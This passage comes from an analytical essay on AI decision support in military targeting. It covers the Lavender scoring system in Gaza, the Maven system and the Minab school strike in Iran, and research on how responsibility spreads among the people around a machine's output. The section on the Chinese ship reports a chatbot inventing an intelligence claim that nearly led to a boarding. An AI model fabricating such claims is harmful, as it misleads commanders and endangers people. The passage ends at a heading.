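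The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Its makers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for other people with similar features. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. His examples of suspicious features included belonging to a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

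The officers didn't describe any test of the rating's calibration, although a rating from 1 to 100 looks like a percentage. The rating served to rank people, and the army chose how far down the ranking to go.

On days when too few people scored above that cut-off, the army attacked people with lower scores because commanders kept demanding more targets. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and one officer said its length depended on where the army set the threshold for a Hamas operative. When the army broadened its definition of an operative, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defense workers, so the machine had learned to mark people like them as militants.

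### What the 10% error figure measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. That 90% is the target list's precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, which a person approving strikes needs to know. With the other 10% marked wrongly, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

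Chance alone would not have distorted the figure much. If the sample had 300 people, the true error rate was probably between about 7% and 13%. A bigger problem is that the staff checked Lavender against their own judgment of who was affiliated with Hamas. If Lavender marked a policeman as an operative and the staff did too, the check would have counted him as a correct result. A 10% error rate would also mean that Lavender had wrongly marked fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's other residents. That would be remarkably accurate for a system searching for a small minority, which is a reason to doubt that the check was strict.

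The figure also applied only to the cut-off in use when the staff took the sample. Suppose the list then had 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly marked. If the army later lowers the cut-off and adds 17,000 people with weaker ratings, 30% of them wrongly marked, the full list has 7,100 errors, or 19%, though officers may still believe the rate is 10%. Each added person has a 30% chance of being wrongly marked, which the 19% average doesn't show.

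According to the officers, Lavender mistakenly flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A reviewer could catch some of these errors by looking at the underlying intelligence, but the army did not require that.

### Twenty seconds and the permitted deaths

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and approved dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man, such as a nurse who had bought a fighter's old phone.

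The 20-second estimate comes from one officer, and other reviewers may have taken longer. But several of the sources described the same lack of scrutiny, and the army's approval of the lists gave reviewers little reason to look further.

The army usually attacked these men at home. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his house. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. On several occasions it reportedly approved more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. These limits resemble the American casualty cut-off values, but the sources described them as permission to kill that many people rather than a trigger for higher review.

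Staff reportedly estimated the number of people in a house by multiplying its usual number of residents by the share of the neighborhood's population that remained. If half of the neighborhood had left, they counted a house of ten as a house of five. But families generally flee together, so the house might hold ten people or none, or twenty if relatives had moved in. The estimate could be right on average across the neighborhood but wrong for nearly every house.

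The limits could matter far more to civilians than Lavender's error rate did. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on marked men, each strike kills 15 bystanders, and ten of the men are not militants. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians. A perfect version of Lavender would prevent only the ten mistaken strikes, which account for 160 of those deaths. Many real strikes surely killed fewer than 15 bystanders, but at any number above zero, improving the score alone would not prevent most of the bystanders' deaths.

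### The Israeli military's reply and later reporting

In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions, and that officers must weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm.

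The statement and the officers' testimony can both be true about how targets were checked, because an army can require an independent examination and an officer under pressure can carry it out in 20 seconds. But they conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant. The Guardian found evidence against the denial in a recording of a talk where a senior officer in Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups from known ones. However, he was talking about fighting in 2021 and stressed that people made the decisions.

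Later reporting supports other parts of Abraham's account. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender gave people a percentage score, and that the army had lowered the human intelligence needed to confirm a prediction from two pieces to one at the start of the war. That same month the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from October 7, 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack that day, but said its methods were lawful.

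These reports also depend heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newspaper. The change in the civilian limits has the strongest support, because the military partly confirmed it. The claim that reviewers mostly approved whatever Lavender produced has good support from several sources, but nobody outside the military can say how often this happened. Nobody can say how many people the army killed because of a Lavender rating but would otherwise have left alone.

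### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the military used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and many other kinds of data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging on a single screen, where Maven can suggest sites and help them decide which to hit first and which weapons to use.

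American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared most of the fixed targets beforehand, so they did not have to find and check each one in 86 seconds. Albergotti's sources said that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, keeps a target list built up over decades, and that people would have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. If ten teams had divided 1,000 targets and worked around the clock for 48 hours, they would have had about 29 minutes for each.

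Reports disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model the military used within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One described it as an interface that does not recommend targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing them. Defense One's account seems more likely, because reporters can easily confuse a program that ranks sites with a chatbot that summarizes documents. Centcom's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said its AI tools help soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

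### How a school stayed on the target list

One of the sites hit on the first morning was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its review of the strike. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation of September 18, 2026, which relied on unnamed officials involved in that review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes Bloomberg's findings. The investigation and earlier reports provide enough information to trace the error from its beginning.

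The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in 2013 it still shared a compound with the base. By about 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The military label was therefore probably correct when it was first applied, but it had been out of date for about ten years.

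The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target information to American commands, never changed the label. It keeps target records in a database from the 1980s that people still update largely by hand, and the replacement is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Each review probably made the entry look more reliable to the next person.

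One analyst did notice changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database that staff use to develop targets. The people who planned the strike never saw the remarks, but even a web search would have shown them the school.

Staff also received general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence. The alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. An alert that a record is old is a sign that the label may be wrong, even though it doesn't show that the building is now a school. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 targets had old records, and 2% of those sites had changed to civilian use. Each of those 300 labels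 would still be 98% likely to be right, but planners who skipped the checks should have expected to hit about six civilian sites.

Staff then put the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom relied too heavily on the program. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why. A user who believed that Maven checked for such problems would have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, even if Maven made no such check.

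Two further checks could have caught the mistake. Intelligence agencies can vet a target on request, and one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this before the first day of a campaign. Nobody has established publicly whether Centcom asked for vetting. The military also had teams for reducing civilian harm, but cuts had shrunk them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

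Checking every target again would have been practical. At ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps would take 167 hours, or about two working days for ten analysts. Because the building was fixed in place, analysts could have made the comparison weeks before the war without losing surprise. Such a check wouldn't catch every error, since some civilian buildings have no sign or website, but it would probably have caught this one.

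### The strike and the death toll

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the strike happened between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning, during classes. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's findings. The first missile hit the lower floor of the school, and a second soon hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Weapons experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war.

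The mission concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile, so the weapon worked as planned. If a commander was shown a high probability that the missile would reach and destroy the building, that number was accurate. The estimate of civilian deaths was probably too low, because staff who believed the building was part of a base had no reason to count pupils. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that an officer who thought the building was military and unoccupied could have judged the strike proportionate.

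Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers. Some early reports said at least 175, and in March UN News (2026) quoted the chair of the UN mission as saying more than 168. Later counts are lower. The local prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), and the mission's September report also gives at least 156. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees. It counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and at least 123 of the dead were children. The Airwars count is the most useful because others can check its list of names.

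### What the inquiries found

In its report published on September 17 (A/HRC/63/61), the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's judgment that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that American officers recklessly aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. It did not conclude that they knew they were attacking a school.

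CNN's account of the ignored alerts supports this finding if the officers who saw the alerts also approved the target. If one person dismissed the alerts and another approved a list that did not mention them, it is harder to say that either knowingly took the risk. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

The mission worked under serious limits. It could not enter Iran, and it interviewed 73 witnesses for a report that also covers the country's violent repression of protesters, as its chair, Sara Hossain, explained in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). It wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, Shalev reports. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, and it cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA notes in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission has strong evidence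 that an American missile was aimed at the school building and hit it, but its evidence about what the officers were thinking is necessarily less direct.

The American government has said much less. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with American attacks on the neighboring base. One of CNN's unnamed sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had not released its findings after more than 120 days. In September Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. The report was still unreleased on September 20, when Torpey summarized Bloomberg's findings. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what role Maven played, and the Pentagon has not answered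 them publicly.

### Human error, machine error and the missing score

Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. They thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software can compare images and search the web much faster than people can. American forces made a similar error without such software in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

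Palantir, which makes Maven, takes a similar view. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing shows the software caused the error, and that Palantir is not responsible for Maven's data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that check for such problems, which it evidently could have built earlier if asked.

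The later reporting revises part of Albergotti's account but not its main point, that the false label came from people and old records rather than from Maven. A human analyst had noticed the changes, but the information got lost between two databases. Bloomberg's sources add that some users trusted the program to catch errors of this kind. With such trust, software can contribute to a mistake even if it works exactly as its maker intended.

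Maven's speed may also have contributed. If one in 500 targets has a wrong label, a staff that prepares 100 targets for the first day will usually hit no wrong site, while one that prepares 1,000 will hit two on average. Faster software leads to more mistakes because it allows more strikes, unless the staff spend some of the time it saves on checking targets. The Pentagon had cut the people who might have done that checking. Leaders who wanted an overwhelming first day would probably have demanded long hours and hurried reviews with older software too, but they might not have reached 1,000 targets.

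No source shows that Maven or any other system displayed a confidence score for the school. The reports describe a label, a place on a recommended list, and users who expected the program to warn them. Minab is therefore evidence about how people treat a machine's recommendations, and only indirectly about how they treat confidence scores. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old labels without checking them, it may have given them a "false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible, but a place on the list could have had that effect without a score. People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiments also changed their answers on the advice of a machine that gave no score.

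An accurate confidence number might have helped. Suppose that 2% of military sites in a region change to another use each year. After ten years without a new check, the chance that a site is still military is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Seeing "82%, last confirmed 2016" beside the building would have given a planner an obvious reason to look again, which "recommended" alone would not. But a classifier that recognized the outline of an old naval building might have given it 0.97, and that misleading number could have made the planner even less likely to check.

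The evidence about Lavender is different because officers say they used a score. The score's main effect came before review, when it determined who was on the list. The reviewer then had 20 seconds to consider a name that the army had already told him to accept, and he could have acted the same way without ever seeing the rating.

### The Chinese ship

A false claim from a chatbot nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China during the same war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly began to make plans and came close to boarding the ship. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst had used a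 chatbot that made up the claim, including the detail that the parts were bound for Iran.

In Minab, the school's label had once been true, and anyone who traced it back would have found a real naval base, but the claim about the cargo had no such origin. Language models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Once an analyst puts a false one into a standard report, readers will tend to assume that it came from an informant or an intercepted message, and each new office that repeats it can look like another source.

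Nothing in the accounts of the episode suggests that the chatbot gave a confidence number, and a number might not have helped, since a model that produces a false claim about a ship's cargo can also attach a high probability to it. ODNI's standards already call for analysts to describe the quality of their sources. Commanders would have learned far more from a sentence saying that the claim came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it than from a percentage. The stakes also made it attractive to act on the claim, because if it had been true, waiting could have let nuclear parts reach Iran. But a ship at sea takes days to reach port, so the staff had time to ask where the claim came from.

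## How responsibility spreads across the people around a number

Many people handled the Minab target before the strike, and each could have thought that somebody else was checking. Researchers have several names for what goes wrong in such a chain, some for what the people in it feel and others for how outsiders assign blame afterward.

### Five notions that are easy to confuse

**Diffusion of responsibility** is the weakening of each person's sense of responsibility when many take part. In the classic experiment, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student then heard a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.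 The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. So five bystanders gave the victim no better chance than one, and help came later. Five officers reviewing a target might likewise catch no more mistakes than one officer who knows nobody else will look. The experiment had only 13 students in each of these two groups, and targeting staff work in turn rather than all at once, so the percentages won't carry over exactly.

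**Displacement of responsibility** means treating an authority as responsible for one's own act ("they told me to"). *Selective Moral Disengagement* (Bandura, 2002) lists it as a way for people to minimize their role in causing harm, along with diffusion, which spreads responsibility around a group ("we all agreed to it"). Displacement doesn't require a group. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, a single experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, and many obeyed. Staff could treat a confidence score as the authority if they believe that headquarters endorses the software.

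**The problem of many hands** arises for whoever investigates afterward. Thompson (1980) pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This can be true even if every official feels fully responsible. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the result and did so willingly, and then to examine the excuses they give on each point.

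A **moral buffer** puts psychological distance between people and the harm they do. Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can become one, even for a person who works alone and has no orders to follow. Her examples include a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and hospital software that predicts when further treatment is futile, which could let a doctor feel that the computer had decided to end life support.

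Cummings cites Milgram's finding that only 35% of volunteers refused to give the shocks when the victim was far away, compared with 70% when the victim was close by. But drone crews who watch people on a screen for long periods can feel close to them and suffer moral injury, as Filler notes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. A list of scores seems more likely than a video feed to act as a buffer, because it doesn't show the people at all.

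**A moral crumple zone** forms when blame lands on the nearest operator instead of spreading across the people involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving. Soon after the crash, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the backup driver might face charges.

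Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish's explanation is that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them. By that reasoning, the analyst would be most likely to be blamed right after a widely reported strike, especially if the software had worked as designed.

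### One strike and six excuses

Suppose the building that scored 0.94 was a clinic, and the strike killed 12 people. Six people who contributed to the strike could each give an honest excuse.

A contractor labeled the training images and, as instructed, marked every walled compound as military, including several clinics. The contractor can truthfully say that nobody mentioned clinics, and that one label among 50,000 hardly affects a score. If a colleague had guessed that the building was military, the analyst could have asked why. But nobody who sees the model's score of 0.94 later in the chain can tell that it is based partly on the contractor's guesses.

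The vendor accurately reported that the software had sorted 94% of test buildings correctly, and left the military to decide where to use it. Palantir made a similar point about Maven's data after the Minab strike. If a consultant had said that the software worked "pretty well", a buyer would probably have asked for details, but "94%" already sounds detailed.

Months before the strike, an officer set the threshold at 0.8. The officer never saw the building and can honestly say they never chose to hit a clinic. If the officer had told the staff to pass on anything they were fairly sure about, the staff would have had to judge each building. By setting a threshold, the officer decided thousands of cases in advance, but the threshold looked more like a software setting than an order.

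The analyst had one minute and was only passing the building on for others to check. The analyst could accept the 0.94 with a click but would have had to argue for rejecting it. The analyst might have discounted the opinion of a colleague known to call everything military, but had no similar experience with the program's mistakes. The analyst may also have expected more blame for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly following it.

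The lawyer's job was to assess the strike on the facts in the folder, which described a military building with no civilians nearby. Lawyers don't normally identify buildings from images. If the folder had included a note that an analyst thought the building was military, the lawyer would probably have asked what the analyst had seen. A score of 0.94 makes it look as if somebody has already answered that question, and the law sets no minimum score for the lawyer to check it against.

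The commander relied on the analyst, the lawyer and the board that validated the target. The 0.94 appeared on the image, in the folder and in the briefing, so one output that staff had copied twice could look like three matching findings. People can more easily recognize a repeated opinion when it carries a colleague's name.

This last difference is one of degree, because a person's claim can also pass through several offices until nobody remembers who first made it. But investigators can question that person if they find them, and this gives people a reason to be careful about what they claim. The prospect of being questioned can't make a model more careful, and the people who built it may be far away.

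Under Thompson's approach, the labeler and the vendor mainly say that they contributed little to the deaths, while the other four mainly say that they didn't know. All six excuses contain some truth, but that doesn't settle whether any of them removes blame. The same strike can also involve several of the five notions. It involves diffusion if the analyst looked less carefully because a lawyer would look next, displacement if the analyst treated the score as the verdict of headquarters, and a moral crumple zone if the inquiry punished only the analyst.

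### Experiments on felt responsibility

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and their colleagues have tested whether AI support makes soldiers feel less responsible. In a pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 cadets play drone operators. In the hard cases, five allied soldiers would die if the cadet held fire, while attacking the enemy put 10, 20 or 30 allies at a 10% to 50% risk of death. If 20 allies faced a 40% risk, for example, eight would die on average in an attack, so holding fire was better.

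Each cadet used three displays and, after each one, rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The last column of the table includes easy cases as well as hard ones.

| What the display showed | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| The area in which allies were at risk | 84.1 | 94.1% |
| That area and a 12-step scale of the risk to allies | 71.7 | 92.6% |
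| That area and a yes-or-no recommendation | 58.6 | 95.8% |

Of the displays tested in these experiments, the risk scale came closest to a number. It made no recommendation and only summarized facts that the cadets could have worked out for themselves, yet they felt less responsible with it and chose no better. The further drop in felt responsibility with the recommendation could be chance. However, the scale used colors from yellow to red to show expected harm, not the system's confidence. With 31 cadets, the size of the effect is also uncertain, and even the lowest average for felt responsibility was well above zero.

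Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of control indirectly. People tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter when they feel that they caused the result, so the cadets estimated the delay between their choice and a tone. The type of display made no clear difference to these estimates. This could mean that the cadets felt equally in control with each type of display but thought it fair to share responsibility with the system. However, the measure may not be very dependable, because hard decisions appeared to weaken the cadets' sense of control in the pilot but strengthen it in the team's next study.

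In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had cadets play drone operators with no AI, with an AI that gave aggressive advice, and with one that gave conservative advice. The advice influenced the cadets' hard decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. So even an AI that recommends restraint may weaken its operator's sense of responsibility. The experiment did not test the effect of confidence numbers.

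The effect was smaller when the team added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). On the same scale, 36 cadets and officers gave an average rating of 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Cutting decision time from 15 seconds to 4 lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8. In a related experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made people more likely to follow bad advice, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI erred. The analyst could make that adjustment only after noticing that the building was a clinic.

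How responsible people feel also seems to depend on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one action felt less responsible than those with more, but having two, four or six made no significant difference. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not save the drone. An analyst who may reject any building but is expected to approve nearly all of them might feel much like the people with one action.

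People who feel less responsible don't necessarily behave worse. In the pilot, the cadets felt least responsible with the yes-or-no recommendation, but their choices were at least as good as with the other displays. The strongest evidence about behavior comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so a six earned six cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them.

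| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers counted any dial setting below full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which may exaggerate the last figure, but the main findings also held when they compared the reported rolls. People apparently found it much easier to ask for a dishonest result when they didn't have to say how to get it. An officer who lowers a threshold to get more targets, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, similarly doesn't have to say "include more people who are probably civilians".

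In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, even though they were paid to comply, while the language models nearly always complied. Analysts might object in the same way if their commander demanded a longer list, but a program produces one once its threshold is lowered.

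Köbis and colleagues measured cheating for small sums. They didn't measure how responsible people felt or vary a confidence figure. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* links behavior and perceived responsibility more directly. People who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have used the AI because they saw it as responsible, or called it responsible to justify having used it.

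AI support doesn't always change what people do. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI that analyzed images had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes. The evidence that AI support makes people feel less responsible is fairly consistent, though most of it comes from one team's small studies. No study has yet tested whether displaying a confidence number such as 0.94 reduces that feeling more than a bare recommendation does.

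### The case that numbers sharpen responsibility

A recorded number can also make it easier to find out who was responsible. If the analyst had passed the clinic on because of a hunch, investigators would have to rely on the analyst's memory. Software can record the score, the threshold, who set it and how many seconds the analyst spent on the image. Filler argues that such records can improve accountability, because human decisions under stress have always been opaque. He sees an audit trail as the evidence for holding a commander to account, not as an excuse for the commander.

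Numbers also make mistakes foreseeable. An officer who approves a list knowing that 94% of its buildings are military can work out roughly how many strikes will hit something else, a calculation the officer can avoid if the buildings are only described as "probably military". An officer who has the number may still not know that a particular building is a clinic, but will find it harder to claim to have had no idea that the strikes would hit clinics. Critics can estimate how many people Lavender wrongly marked only because somebody measured an error rate.

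People may also take more care if they expect to explain themselves. Cummings describes a 2000 experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator. Those people made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. A log might have a similar effect on targeting staff, but only if they believe somebody will read it and question them.

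Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. The Pentagon's investigators could presumably trace the alerts that officials ignored before the Minab strike, but the Pentagon has not published what they found. People can also falsify what goes into a record, as American units did with body counts in Vietnam.

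Even an accurate log can protect people from blame. If it shows a score of 0.94 and a threshold of 0.8, it proves that the analyst followed the procedure, and an inquiry could stop there when it should go on to examine the procedure itself. Filler warns that leaders can use confidence scores and formal checks as "moral insulation", so that they see a killing as technically authorized rather than as their own act.

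A log can also lead investigators to the wrong person. It records the analyst's click with a name and a time, but it may not include the instructions to the labeler or a commander's demand for more targets. Investigators who follow the log will reach the analyst first, and a moral crumple zone can form if they stop there.

What people must write down when they set a threshold may therefore matter more than whether the software records the score. A setting marked only "more targets" works much like the dial in the cheating experiments. If the officer had to sign a statement that the lower threshold would add an estimated 400 civilians to the list, the choice would be closer to writing out a rule, and many more people in the experiments stayed honest when they had to do that.

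## Whether anyone remains responsible for a wrongful death

People tend to feel less responsible when software advises them, but this feeling doesn't make them less responsible. A driver who runs a red light and feels no guilt is still to blame. Philosophers and lawyers judge responsibility by what a person controlled and knew, and some of them think AI can leave nobody to blame.

### What blame requires

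Most philosophers accept two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to affect whether the harm happened. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the fault. Under the knowledge condition, the person must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is blameless if the pharmacy mislabeled it, but not if she didn't read the label.

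People can be responsible for a death without being to blame for it. They are answerable for a death if others may demand an explanation from them, and perhaps an apology. They are blameworthy only if they also acted wrongly and have no good excuse. A responsibility gap occurs when blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the problem with an argument about machines that learn:

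1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they gain experience, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm they cause.

One of his examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings since it was installed.

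In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that the manufacturer knows how elevators perform overall, such as that 97% of them operate within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses the figure because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing how it will turn out. For example, drunk drivers who get home safely 97% of the time are still to blame if they crash.

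In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a related argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender.

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the aircraft's choice.
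3. The commander who sent the aircraft is not responsible, because it chose its own target.
4. The aircraft is not responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases his first premise on respect. He argues that even enemies are owed someone who accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and the reasons for the killing. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

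Sparrow concedes an exception to the premise about the commander. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks a truly autonomous weapon would be more like a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to take the blame.

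### When a person approves each strike

The classifier that gave the analyst's building a score of 0.94 is much closer to artillery than to a child soldier, because it has no aims of its own and can't fire. The crew attacks the building if, and only if, the commander signs the order. The commander therefore controls whether the building is attacked, and Sparrow's premise about the commander fails.

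Sparrow expected this reply. He agreed that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but thought the speed of combat would eventually push people out of the decision. He also argued that a version of the problem remains when people depend on AI for their information. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks nearby aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the display is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft.

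Human approval therefore satisfies the control condition but may not satisfy the knowledge condition. Officers can check whether a target is correct without knowing how the software chose it, and a web search would have shown the planners of the Minab strike that their target was a school. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far in arguing that an officer who approves an AI-generated target "is not verifying anything" because even developers can't fully reconstruct why a model classified something as it did. The argument is stronger for a score based on thousands of phone records, which nobody could review in 20 seconds. But an officer who knows that a check is impossible can still refuse to approve the strike, and a superior who allows only 20 seconds has chosen to make checking impossible.

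The commander's ignorance is an excuse only if it was reasonable to rely on the score, given how accurate it had been, the time available and what else the staff could have found out.

### Critics of the gap

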